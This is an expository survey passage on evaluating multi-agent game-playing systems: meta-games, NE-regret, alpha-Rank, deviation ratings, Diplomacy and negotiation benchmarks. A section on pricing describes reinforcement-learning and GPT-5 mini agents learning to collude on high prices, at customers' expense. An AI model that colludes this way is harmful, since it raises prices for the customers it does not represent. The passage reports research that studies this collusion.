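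A population trained for coverage can still be a poor set of exploiters, like the population that contains only the uniform player. In the earlier game where a fourth strategy beats rock, paper and scissors by 2/5, Global PSRO with exact calculations starts from rock and first adds paper. It then finds a least exploitable mixture of the two, such as playing rock with probability 0.35 and paper otherwise. Against this mixture, the fourth strategy earns 0.4, paper 0.35 and scissors 0.3, so the method adds the fourth strategy. The population now has an effectivity of zero, and training can stop without adding scissors. But relative to this population, an agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of only 2/5, even though scissors would beat it every round.

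## Meta-game evaluation: agents as strategies in an estimated game

Researchers also use a population to rank its own members. They treat each agent as a strategy in an empirical game and calculate its score from the payoff table. When the strategies are whole agents, or methods for training agents, researchers call the table a meta-game. A player's only choice in a meta-game is which agent to send in.

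Three Go programs provide a small example. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, discuss a version of AlphaGo that relies on a value network, another that relies on a policy network, and a separate program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the row player are:

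| | Value | Policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Policy** | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Zen** | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

Three different scores calculated from this table give three different results:

| Program | Uniform score | NE-regret | Restricted exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0.07 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Policy** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Zen** | −0.27 | 0 | 1 |

The policy version has the best uniform score, the value version has the lowest restricted exploitability, and all three versions tie on NE-regret. The rankings differ because each score weights the opponents differently.

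### The opponents behind each score

The uniform score is an agent's average payoff against every agent in the table:

uniform score of x = (1/m) × Σ over y of u(x, y)

This is the same calculation as the population return of the rock-paper-scissors bots. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to meet each opponent on the list. The policy version ranks first because a third of its opponents are Zen, which it always beats.

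NE-regret replaces the equal weights with an equilibrium of the meta-game. If σ* is a mixture that forms an equilibrium when every player uses it, then:

NE-regret of x = u(σ*, σ*) − u(x, σ*)

For the Go programs, σ* plays the value version 62.5% of the time, the policy version 12.5% and Zen 25%. Each program earns 0 against this mixture. In any equilibrium, the agents played with positive probability earn the same payoff against the mixture, because if one earned less than another, a player would do better by dropping it. Each of these agents therefore has an NE-regret of 0.

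Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) introduced the measure in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*. In that game, six programs run competing computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days. Researchers had tested new agents against the basic ones supplied with the game, or against whichever tournament entries they picked. Jordan and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, combinations of strategies close to an equilibrium are more plausible opponents, because players have little reason to switch strategies. They call this a starting point at best, since a new strategy can change which combinations are stable.

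Finding the equilibrium took a lot of computation, because each simulated game occupied seven processors for an hour. Six strategies can fill six seats in 462 ways, so Jordan and colleagues assigned strategies to pairs of seats instead, which left 56 combinations. For the 2005 tournament agents, they found no equilibrium in which each pair used a single strategy. They found a mixed one using replicator dynamics, which repeatedly increases the share of strategies that earn more than the average and reduces the share of the rest. One of the six agents, GoBlueOval, was not in the resulting mixture, so results against it would not affect any agent's NE-regret.

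Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, also scores agents by their payoff against an equilibrium. It is defined for two-player zero-sum games, where the equilibrium payoff in a symmetric table is 0, so an agent's Nash average is the negative of its NE-regret. Balduzzi and colleagues measure payoffs in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. If there are several equilibria, they use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. A symmetric zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium.

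Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoid equilibria and model how agents spread through a population by imitation:

1. Everyone in the population starts with the same agent.
2. Very rarely, one individual switches to a different agent at random.
3. Individuals compare results in pairs and tend to copy whichever agent is doing better, until the newcomer has either taken over or died out.
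4. The process repeats indefinitely, and an agent's score is the share of time for which the whole population uses it.

The parameter α sets how strongly individuals favour better results. When α is high, a newcomer that beats the current agent almost always takes over, even if its advantage is small. In the Go example, the population would move from Zen to the policy version, then to the value version, and back to Zen. Each program has exactly one rival that can replace it, so the population spends a third of its time on each. The size of the margins doesn't affect these shares, although it determines the equilibrium weights.

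α-Rank therefore assumes that opponents come from a population that keeps adopting whatever currently wins, whether or not it ever settles down. It is also easier to compute in games that are not zero-sum. The time it takes grows polynomially with the number of combinations of agents, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is intractable in general.

### How NE-regret differs from exploitability

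In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns 0 against the uniform equilibrium, so always-rock has an NE-regret of 0, the same as the uniform player. But its restricted exploitability against the three moves is 1, as before. NE-regret measures how an agent does against sensible opponents who have not prepared for it, while restricted exploitability measures how much its worst opponent gains.

Restricted exploitability uses a different opponent for each agent, while NE-regret uses the same mixture for all. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's NE-regret is what the equilibrium mixture earns against it. A mixture cannot earn more than its best member, so NE-regret never exceeds restricted exploitability over the same population. An agent with low NE-regret can still have high restricted exploitability, as always-rock does.

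The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. In the game from the previous section, a2 beats a1 by 0.1 and a3 by 2, while a3 beats a1 by 3. The equilibrium is to always play a2, so a1 has an NE-regret of 0.1 and a3 has one of 2. But a1 has a restricted exploitability of 3, because its worst opponent is a3, while a3 has one of 2. Agent a1 is therefore a better choice than a3 if opponents play the equilibrium, but a worse one if they choose their agent after seeing the player's choice.

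### Copies and newcomers

As the earlier example with a second scissors player showed, copies can change an agent's average payoff but not its restricted exploitability. The table below adds NE-regret, for a population of rock, paper and a varying number of identical scissors players:

| Copies of scissors | Rock's uniform score | Paper's uniform score | Scissors' uniform score | NE-regret of each | Restricted exploitability of each |
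|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **8** | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With eight copies of scissors, rock's uniform score is far higher than paper's, although neither strategy has changed. NE-regret stays at 0 because the equilibrium divides the same one-third probability among the copies. Someone could therefore raise rock's uniform score by submitting more scissors players, without changing the other two scores.

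Copies also affect α-Rank. With two scissors players and a high α, two agents beat paper but only one beats each of the other agents, so the population leaves paper twice as quickly. In the long run it spends 40% of the time on rock, 20% on paper and 20% on each copy of scissors, so rock ranks first here too.

NE-regret is more sensitive to a single new agent. Suppose the table contains only a1 and a3 before a2 joins:

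| Agent | NE-regret before | NE-regret after | Restricted exploitability before | Restricted exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| **a3** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Before a2 is added, the equilibrium puts all its weight on a3, and a1 looks much worse than a3. After a2 is added, the equilibrium puts all its weight on a2, and a1 looks much better than a3. Adding a2 therefore reverses the order of a1 and a3, even though their results against each other are unchanged. It also reduces a1's NE-regret, whereas adding an opponent can never reduce restricted exploitability.

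Not every new agent has this effect. If a new agent earns no more than the equilibrium payoff against σ*, then σ* is still an equilibrium of the larger game, and the existing agents keep their scores as long as the researcher continues to use σ*. If it earns more, its NE-regret against σ* is negative, and σ* is not an equilibrium of the larger game. For example, scissors has an NE-regret of −1 against the equilibrium of a table that contains only rock and paper.

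A small change in the payoffs can also shift the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents, A, B and C. A beats B by 1 + ε, B beats C by 1 + ε, and C beats A by 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below 1/2, the agents form a cycle and all have an NE-regret of 0. Above 1/2, A beats both others and the equilibrium consists of A alone. If ε goes from 0.49 to 0.51, no payoff changes by more than 0.04, but B's NE-regret jumps from 0 to 1.51. Sampling error in an estimated table can easily be as large as 0.04, so a single NE-regret figure can be misleading.

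### Li and Wellman's procedure

Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this uncertainty by analyzing many versions of the meta-game. Their strategies are training methods, not individual agents. The same method can produce very different agents when it starts from a different random seed. In a negotiation game, for instance, two runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. The procedure has five steps:

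1. Train each method several times with different seeds, and keep the agent from every run.
2. For each method, draw as many runs as it has, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all. Treat the method as a strategy that picks one of the drawn agents at random.
3. Build the meta-game from the average payoffs between methods. If the seats in the game are unequal, assign them at random, which makes the meta-game symmetric.
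4. Find an equilibrium and calculate each method's scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and report the average and spread of the scores.

This resampling is called bootstrapping. With ten runs per method, any given run is missing from about 35% of the draws, so if a method owes its score to one lucky run, its score will vary widely between draws. Repeating the analysis takes no extra games, because the researchers have already recorded the payoffs between every pair of agents. However, resampling can't reveal behaviour that none of the ten runs produced.

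If the game has several equilibria, the researcher must choose one in step 4. Suppose two negotiating agents, A and B, use different conventions. Each earns 1 when paired with a copy of itself and 0 when paired with the other. All A, all B, and an even mixture of the two are each equilibria. B has an NE-regret of 1 against the first and 0 against the other two, so its score depends on which equilibrium the researcher chooses.

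Li and Wellman choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which here is the even mixture, reasoning that a more varied set of opponents rewards agents that can cope with many kinds of rational play. This choice is a convention, not a prediction of what players will do. In this example, the even mixture is the worst of the three equilibria for the players, who earn only 1/2 each because they often fail to coordinate.

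Finding the highest-entropy equilibrium is hard in general but practical for two-player tables of this size. Li and Wellman use a mixed-integer program with variables for the probabilities and a yes-or-no variable for each method that shows whether the equilibrium leaves it out. Every method the equilibrium includes must earn the equilibrium payoff, and no method may earn more. They approximate the entropy formula with short straight segments so that a standard solver can handle it. Outside zero-sum games, more than one equilibrium may have the highest entropy.

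### The negotiation study

Li and Wellman tested the procedure on Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts. If they never agree, both get 0.

The study used two settings. In the first, players have ten rounds and lose nothing by waiting, so the negotiation resembles an ultimatum near the end. In the second, there are up to 30 rounds, but each round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and payoffs shrink by 6.5% per round. Each round of delay therefore cuts a deal's expected value by about 18%.

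The 17 methods included self-play, population training and several forms of search, along with three scripted strategies. The Tough strategy never accepts an offer and always demands the most it can get. The Soft strategy always accepts, and makes random offers if it has to go first. The third picks its moves at random.

With 10 seeds per method, there were 170 agents and 28,900 ordered pairs. At 20,000 simulations per pair, a full table takes about 580 million games for each setting. A payoff between 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of at most 5, so the standard error of each entry is no more than about 0.035. Li and Wellman then analyzed a million resampled meta-games. These are some of the results:

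| Method | NE-regret, first setting | Uniform score, first setting | NE-regret, second setting | Uniform score, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R-NaD with search** | 0.002 | 6.158 | 0.000 | 6.147 |
| **G-Search** | 0.010 | 6.215 | 0.005 | 6.078 |
| **R-NaD** | 0.045 | 5.977 | 0.045 | 6.121 |
| **IDPPO with search** | 0.480 | 6.088 | 0.450 | 5.820 |
| **MAPPO** | 0.721 | 5.602 | 1.135 | 5.306 |
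| **FCP** | 1.116 | 5.804 | 0.360 | 5.864 |
| **Tough** | 1.801 | 4.017 | 4.542 | 2.685 |
| **Soft** | 3.189 | 3.773 | 1.918 | 4.352 |
| **Random moves** | 4.274 | 2.391 | 4.161 | 2.370 |

R-NaD is a self-play method that reached human-level play in the board game Stratego. G-Search looks ahead during both training and play. IDPPO and MAPPO are self-play methods that differ in whether the two players share a neural network. FCP (fictitious co-play) collects agents of varying skill from many self-play runs and trains a new agent to do well with all of them.

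In the first setting, the two scores rank FCP and MAPPO in opposite orders. FCP's uniform score is 0.20 higher than MAPPO's, but its NE-regret is also 0.40 higher, which is worse. Both differences are well outside the 95% confidence intervals. FCP ranks tenth of the 17 methods by uniform score but fourteenth by NE-regret, behind every other trained method.

Li and Wellman found that FCP's agents were very willing to agree, which probably explains the difference. Accepting a poor offer is better than getting nothing from an opponent like Tough, but a skilled opponent can exploit this willingness when there is no penalty for waiting. A third measure supports this explanation. Li and Wellman multiplied each method's payoff against the equilibrium by the equilibrium's own payoff, and FCP scored 38.7 to MAPPO's 32.8. FCP earned less than MAPPO did, so its opponents must have earned more.

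Weak opponents can easily produce a gap like the one in the uniform scores. A lead of 0.20 in an average over 17 methods is a total of about 3.4 points. FCP and MAPPO could differ by that much if one earned just over 1 point more against each of the three scripted strategies and they did equally well against everything else. Li and Wellman conclude that NE-regret is better at identifying robust methods, partly because the top four methods were the same, in the same order, in both settings.

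In the second setting, where delay carries a large penalty, FCP did better than MAPPO on both scores. Tough had higher NE-regret than random moves. A training method's scores therefore depend on the rules of the game as well as the opponents.

The confidence intervals show how much the scores depend on the training runs. R-NaD with search and G-Search are too close to separate by NE-regret, and both often belong to the equilibrium, where every strategy scores 0. In the second setting, the method that used only the final agent from PSRO had an interval from about 0.7 to 1.1, wide enough to change its rank.

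Li and Wellman also trained exploiters against the agents and found that most methods reliably produced approximate equilibria of the negotiation game. These methods' NE-regrets still varied widely. As in the concert example, an agent can be part of one equilibrium but do poorly against players from another.

Li and Wellman drew a diagram with an arrow from each method to its restricted best response, the method that earned the most against it. The best response to Soft was Tough, as one would expect. MAPPO and IDPPO often had arrows pointing back to themselves, which suggests that self-play had trained them to do well mainly with agents trained by the same method.

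### Newer ratings and language models

Nash averaging can also score agents on tasks. One player picks an agent, and the other picks the task on which that agent will do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents and 54 Atari games. Human players tied with the best programs of the time, because the second player favoured the games that programs found hard. This keeps extra easy games in a benchmark from skewing the results, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that it may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many more are available. Because the score ignores copies of a task, evaluators also can't give important tasks extra weight.

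The same objection applies to opponents. If most real opponents will be versions of the same agent, an average weighted by how common each opponent is will be more informative than NE-regret. Li and Wellman accept this point and recommend measuring regret against flawed opponents when there is good reason to expect them.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging to games that are not zero-sum and to any number of players. In such games, adding a copy of an agent can change which equilibrium the researcher selects, and so change the ratings. The method therefore uses coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random draw assigns each player a strategy, and no player would gain on average by ignoring the draw and always using the same strategy.

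A strategy's deviation rating is how much a player would gain by always using it instead of playing the strategy drawn for them. At an equilibrium, this gain is never above zero. To choose among the many equilibria, Marris and colleagues first make the largest gain as small as possible. They fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit, then repeat the process for the rest. The ratings are unique, and adding copies of a strategy doesn't change them. Linear programming is enough to calculate them.

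In the example with two negotiating conventions, the draw assigns A to both players half the time and B to both the other half. They always coordinate and earn 1. A player who always used A, or always used B, would earn only 1/2, so both agents get a rating of −1/2. Like the highest-entropy equilibrium, this method rates A and B equally, but it doesn't assume that the players often fail to coordinate.

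Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help select good strategies. They started with eight random strategies for each player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. Both uniform scores and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. The test covered just two games, but it is useful evidence because the ratings are evaluated by results outside the meta-game.

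They applied the method to language models using 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a task. The first two compete for the higher score, while the third earns more when the gap between their scores is larger. This favours tasks that separate the models, whereas Nash averaging favours tasks that are hard for all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each strong on a different task. Uniform scores and Elo ratings gave nearly the same results as each other, without the four-way tie.

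The language models in that study never played each other, but in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played every possible match-up in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The paper reports average payoffs, deviation ratings, and payoffs after replicator dynamics had made the more successful models more common. In the unmodified dilemmas, the models consistently defected. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms to encourage cooperation, such as binding contracts or a mediator who could act for the players. With these mechanisms, cooperation became considerably more frequent once the more successful models had spread. A simple average over the six models would therefore understate how well the mechanisms work among players who adapt.

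In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) also apply Li and Wellman's approach to language-model agents that set prices. They compare these agents with learning algorithms by payoff against individual opponents and by regret against an equilibrium mixture.

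## Reference populations in games where both players can gain

The pricing game that Luo and colleagues used to compare algorithms is general-sum. Its two firms both earn more if they keep prices high and less in a price war. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff determines the agent's, but in a general-sum game an opponent can gain without hurting the agent, hurt the agent without gaining, or raise both payoffs. A reference population therefore contains possible partners as well as exploiters.

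### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

In each round, the players move at the same time. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game lasts ten rounds, and both players know this.

Besides always cooperating and always defecting, consider three strategies:

- Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
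- Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game.
- The late defector plays tit for tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth.

Always-cooperate and tit for tat each earn 30 points against a copy of themselves. Take 30 as the baseline, so that an agent's score is how much more than 30 the best opponent in the population earns against it. The payoffs are:

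| Opponent | Opponent's payoff against always-cooperate | Always-cooperate's payoff | Opponent's payoff against tit for tat | Tit for tat's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always-defect** | 50 | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| **Late defector** | 32 | 27 | 32 | 27 |

With only the first three opponents in the population, no player defects, so both agents score 0. Adding always-defect raises always-cooperate's score to 20 and leaves tit for tat's at 0. Adding the late defector as well raises tit for tat's score to 2.

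These scores of 20 and 2 equal the full values. No opponent can earn more than 5 points a round, so 50 is the most anyone can take from always-cooperate. Against tit for tat, an opponent who defects before the last round gains 2 points at once but loses 3 in the next round. Each further defection in a row loses another 2 points, because the opponent earns 1 in that round instead of 3. Only a defection in the last round goes unpunished, so the most an opponent can earn is 32.

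The same population does not reveal a weakness in the late defector, which earns 28 against a copy of itself. None of the five strategies earns more than 28 against it, but an opponent that starts defecting in round nine earns 30. An opponent that starts in round eight can exploit that one, and so on back to always-defect, which no strategy can exploit.

### Whose payoff, and over what baseline

Always-defect earns only 14 points against tit for tat, below the baseline of 30, but it cuts tit for tat's payoff from 30 to 9. A score that measures the opponent's gain misses this 21-point loss, so anyone reporting an exploitability score has to specify whose payoff it measures.

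*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability in zero-sum games and the agent's payoff against a best response in general-sum games. The second measure needs a rule for ties, because two responses can be equally good for the opponent but give the agent very different payoffs. Suppose the agent is negotiating and insists on taking the whole pool of goods, worth 10 points. The opponent gets 0 whether it accepts or refuses, but the agent gets 10 if the opponent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The paper breaks ties in the agent's favour, whereas Luo and colleagues break them against the agent.

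When a game has no single value to serve as the baseline, a researcher can use what the agent earns against a copy of itself. Another option is the safety value, the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. It is 10 here because always defecting earns at least 1 point a round.

A third option is a bargaining solution. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) uses the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their safety values. In this game, both players cooperate throughout and get 30 points each. This is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed last round, but not when the players know there are ten rounds, because either player could gain by defecting in the last one.

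The table shows full exploitability under each baseline:

| Agent | Most an opponent can earn | Gain over the agent's payoff against its copy | Gain over 30 | Gain over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Tit for tat** | 32 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| **Late defector** | 30 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **Always-defect** | 10 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

A fixed baseline shifts every score by the same amount without changing their order. The own-copy baseline differs between agents, so it can change the order, and here it makes tit for tat and the late defector tie. Always-defect ranks best under all three baselines, even though two copies of it earn a third of what two cooperators earn. Low exploitability is therefore a poor goal on its own when players can gain by cooperating.

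If a game has only one equilibrium, the opponent's equilibrium payoff is a natural baseline. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses it for matching pennies with unequal prizes, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The paper fits an opponent to half of a language model's replies and tests it on the other half, to avoid an upward bias.

When the models had no randomizer, this opponent earned between 15.9% (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56.2% (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than its equilibrium payoff. When they had one, its gains ranged from −1.5% to 13.7%. The lowest figure was for Claude Haiku 5.5, but an opponent that knew that model's exact probabilities might still gain as much as 14.3%. Percentages make results comparable across prizes of different sizes, but they would be ambiguous in the concert game, where a player's equilibrium payoff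 can be 3, 2 or 1.2.

### Pricing algorithms that collude

Luo and colleagues asked whether pricing algorithms would still collude if each firm chose its algorithm rationally and had limited time to adapt. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in every round. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers stay with the other. When each unit costs both firms 1 to produce, each firm earns 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the price that maximizes their joint profit. The collusion index measures how far average profit has moved from the competitive level toward the joint maximum, so an average of 0.28 is 50%.

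A strategy in the meta-game combines a type of pretrained policy with a rule for adapting it during play. Luo and colleagues call this a meta-strategy. They trained pairs of agents together and sorted the resulting policies into three types:

- Competitive policies collude little even with their training partners.
- Fragile colluders keep prices high with their partners, but a best response can exploit them.
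- Robust colluders do well with both.

Each policy depends only on the last round's two prices, so Luo and colleagues could calculate an exact best response to it. They record both players' payoffs when the policy plays against that best response. If the payoffs are lopsided, the opponent is exploiting the policy. If both are low, the policy is safe but gains little from cooperation. If both are high, the players cooperate even though the opponent is playing a best response. The two payoffs together distinguish always-defect from tit for tat better than a single exploitability score does.

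The largest experiments ran Q-learning agents for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms update prices every 15 minutes. The collusion index was about 70% in an equilibrium of fragile colluders that adapted quickly, and about 50% in a mixed equilibrium that also included robust colluders. Collusion can therefore persist even when each firm picks its algorithm in its own interest, at least among the ten meta-strategies tested.

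The result depended on the number of rounds and on whether the firms had equal costs. With only 3,000 rounds, the equilibrium put 83% of its weight on robust colluders that adapted slowly, because fragile ones had less time to adjust. When one firm had lower costs, it preferred competitive policies and collusion broke down. A 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 75.9% with a larger cost difference, but it gave both firms the same algorithm settings.

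The choice of rivals also mattered. A Q-learner with random starting values did poorly against pretrained Q-learners. But when Luo and colleagues added it to a group of agents using UCB, an algorithm that balances prices that have earned well against prices it has rarely tried, it received 48% of the weight in the mixed equilibrium. The UCB agents colluded readily with each other but were easier to exploit.

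### When the best opponent is the best partner

Luo and colleagues also tested six versions of the language model GPT-5 mini over 50 rounds with four possible prices. The versions differed in the strategy hint in their prompt and in the past games they could see. One version, called the adapter here, had instructions to predict its opponent's strategy and best respond to it, along with a record of games against tit for tat. These are its results against itself and two other versions:

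| Opponent | Opponent's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Version with no hint and no past games** | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| **Version with past games against a robust colluder** | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With the own-copy baseline of 0.29, the adapter's restricted exploitability is 0.02, because the third opponent earns 0.31 against it. But the adapter also earns 0.31, so the opponent that counts as exploiting it is also its best partner. The version with no hint scores −0.04 by the same measure, although it reduces the adapter's profit from 0.29 to 0.23. Luo and colleagues describe this version as exploiting the adapter, which is reasonable if exploitability is measured by the adapter's payoff.

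Each figure is an average of 40 runs, given to only two decimal places, so the gain of 0.02 could partly be noise or rounding. Luo and colleagues describe the two colluding versions' profits of 0.29 to 0.31 as close to perfect collusion, but these are only about 60% to 75% on their own index. In either case, customers pay for the firms' shared gain, and a payoff table for the two firms does not include customers.

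In games where both players can gain, Luo and colleagues note that high NE-regret, the shortfall against an equilibrium mixture, may reflect an inability to cooperate or openness to exploitation. The version with no hint is an example of the first. None of the six versions earns more against it than its own copy does, so its restricted exploitability is zero. But it earns only about 0.24 against the equilibrium mixture, whose members average about 0.30 with each other, so its NE-regret is 0.059.

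The randomly initialized Q-learner is an example of the other cause. It earns 0.29 against a copy of itself but 0.27 against fast-adapting fragile colluders, which earn 0.31 against it. The difference is visible in both players' payoffs in each match-up but not in NE-regret alone.

### Copies that unite against an exploiter

With more than two players, copies of the agent can also help one another. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and one player's units can support another's attack or defence. The "no-press" version bans negotiation, but players still need each other's help to win.

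*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates an agent's exploitability by placing one exploiter among six copies of the agent. If all seven players were identical, each would score one-seventh on average. On each turn, the exploiter samples possible orders for its own units and a few sets of orders that the copies might give. It then picks the orders that lead to the positions a neural network rates highest on average.

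The few-shot exploiter takes its candidate orders from a program that imitates human players and its position evaluations from a separate training run. It uses nothing from the agent except a few samples of the agent's orders, which makes comparisons between agents fairer. A second, stronger exploiter also uses the agent's candidate orders and position evaluations.

The tests covered three training methods. Iterated best response trains against the latest agent only. The other two, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, are forms of fictitious play, which trains against past agents as well. FPPI-1 learns to imitate the average of all the best responses found so far, and FPPI-2 imitates only the newest. With four samples of the copies' orders, the exploiters achieved these gains, apparently measured above one-seventh:

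| Method | Few-shot exploiter | Strongest exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| **Iterated best response** | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| **FPPI-1** | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| **FPPI-2** | 0.14 | 0.41 |

FPPI-1 looks by far the most exploitable in the few-shot test, but FPPI-2 looks the most exploitable when the exploiter is stronger. All the figures are lower bounds, so neither ranking is certain to match the ranking by full exploitability.

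Anthony and colleagues also warn that an agent can do well on the few-shot test without being good at Diplomacy. Copies of the agent could all follow fixed moves and unite against any player who deviates. One exploiter would then face six coordinated opponents and gain little. The same agent could be useless against six strangers, who wouldn't know the plan or help enforce it.

A simple check is to put one copy of the agent among six other players. Anthony and colleagues did this with two reference populations. One consisted only of DipNet, an earlier program trained to imitate human games, and the other contained 15 of their own trained agents. The average scores were:

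| Method | Among six copies of DipNet | Among six of the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **FPPI-1** | 26.4% | 9.3% |
| **Iterated best response** | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| **FPPI-2** | 19.4% | 17.6% |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two populations. Familiarity with human play seems to matter in the DipNet test. All three methods took some of their candidate orders from the program that imitates humans. When Anthony and colleagues removed these from iterated best response, its score among DipNet players fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, while its score among trained agents barely changed. They suggest that the human examples keep an agent's style close enough to DipNet's to be compatible with it.

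### Choosing a population when the partners are known

If a researcher knows which players the agent will face, the population should contain them, weighted by how often they will appear. DipNet is probably a better stand-in for human Diplomacy players than a group of stronger programs that play differently from people.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose 90% of partners play tit for tat and 10% always defect. The late defector averages 29.7 points, tit for tat 27.9, always-cooperate 27 and always-defect 13.6. With the shares reversed, always-cooperate falls to 3, while tit for tat earns 11.1 and always-defect 10.4. Tit for tat does better than always-defect as long as more than one partner in 17 plays tit for tat.

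These averages describe only the expected partners, so the population should still include exploiters in case the actual partners are different. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* studies strategies designed for opponents who make mistakes but tend to avoid costly ones. In zero-sum games, one such strategy was highly exploitable by a fully rational opponent, while another method that also planned for imperfect opponents was much less exploitable.

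If partners will adapt in use, they should also be able to adapt in the test. Luo and colleagues paired Q-learning policies from separate training runs and did not let them learn further. The policies had learned to collude with their original partners, but most of the new pairs earned less than they would have at competitive prices. Testing each policy only with its training partner would not have shown this.

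### Choosing a population when they are not

When the partners are unknown, a researcher might choose the agent with the best guaranteed payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this favours always-defect, which guarantees 10 points, over tit for tat, which guarantees 9. The guarantee is one point higher, but always-defect earns only 14 points when paired with tit for tat, while a cooperative player earns 30.

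One can instead compare the agent's payoff with each partner to the most that any strategy could earn with that partner. This avoids rewarding mutual defection, but no agent may do well with everyone. Always-cooperate and grim trigger, for example, behave identically until someone defects against them. Suppose an agent first defects in round k and, as is then best against either partner, keeps defecting:

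- Against grim trigger it earns 12 + 2k. The best possible is 32, so it falls short by 20 − 2k.
- Against always-cooperate it earns 52 − 2k. The best possible is 50, so it falls short by 2k − 2.

The two shortfalls add up to 18 for every k, and to 22 if the agent never defects. Every agent, including one that picks k at random, therefore falls at least 9 points short with one of these partners. The agent can find out which partner it has only by defecting, and grim trigger responds to a defection by defecting in every remaining round.

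*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that in some repeated games with three or more actions per player, every strategy has some adaptive partner with whom it earns less than the best of a fixed set of strategies would. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average shortfall can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 in large games. A larger reference population can reveal such partners, but no agent will do well with all of them.

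Some partners also change how the agent behaves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that opponents could influence language-model agents through the way they played, sometimes to exploit them and sometimes to reach outcomes that were better for both. The experiments covered only games with two players and two actions, and the agents could not talk to each other. A population of fixed strategies contains no such opponents, so testing against it can miss both the exploitation and the mutual gains.

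When an agent's partners are unknown, a useful population therefore includes players that retaliate, forgive, learn and follow different conventions, as well as players trained to exploit. Forgiving players are needed to test whether an agent can restore cooperation after it breaks down, because grim triggers never cooperate again after a defection. In the pricing study, the adapter kept trying high prices after long periods of competition and gradually restored cooperation with two of the other versions.

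## Exploiters that the population does not contain

Even a varied population can lack the opponent that would do best against a particular agent. Researchers measure the effect of this by scoring the same agents twice, once against a population and once with a stronger search for exploiters. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, exploitability measured against the population was about 75% of that measured with trained exploiters. The gap has sometimes been far wider in poker and Go.

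### Pooling strategies in Leduc poker

When exact best responses take too long to compute, researchers often measure regret in a combined game, where players can switch only to strategies that the training methods under comparison have produced. Wang, Ma and Wellman checked this approach in Leduc poker, where they could also compute the true regret.

The comparison covered three versions of PSRO: Nash response, fictitious play and PRD. Each version ran three times with different random seeds and produced 150 strategies per run, so the pool had 1,350 strategies for each player and about 1.8 million pairings. Each run had only played its own strategies against each other, which covered one-ninth of the pairings. At 1,000 hands per pairing, playing the rest took about 1.6 billion hands.

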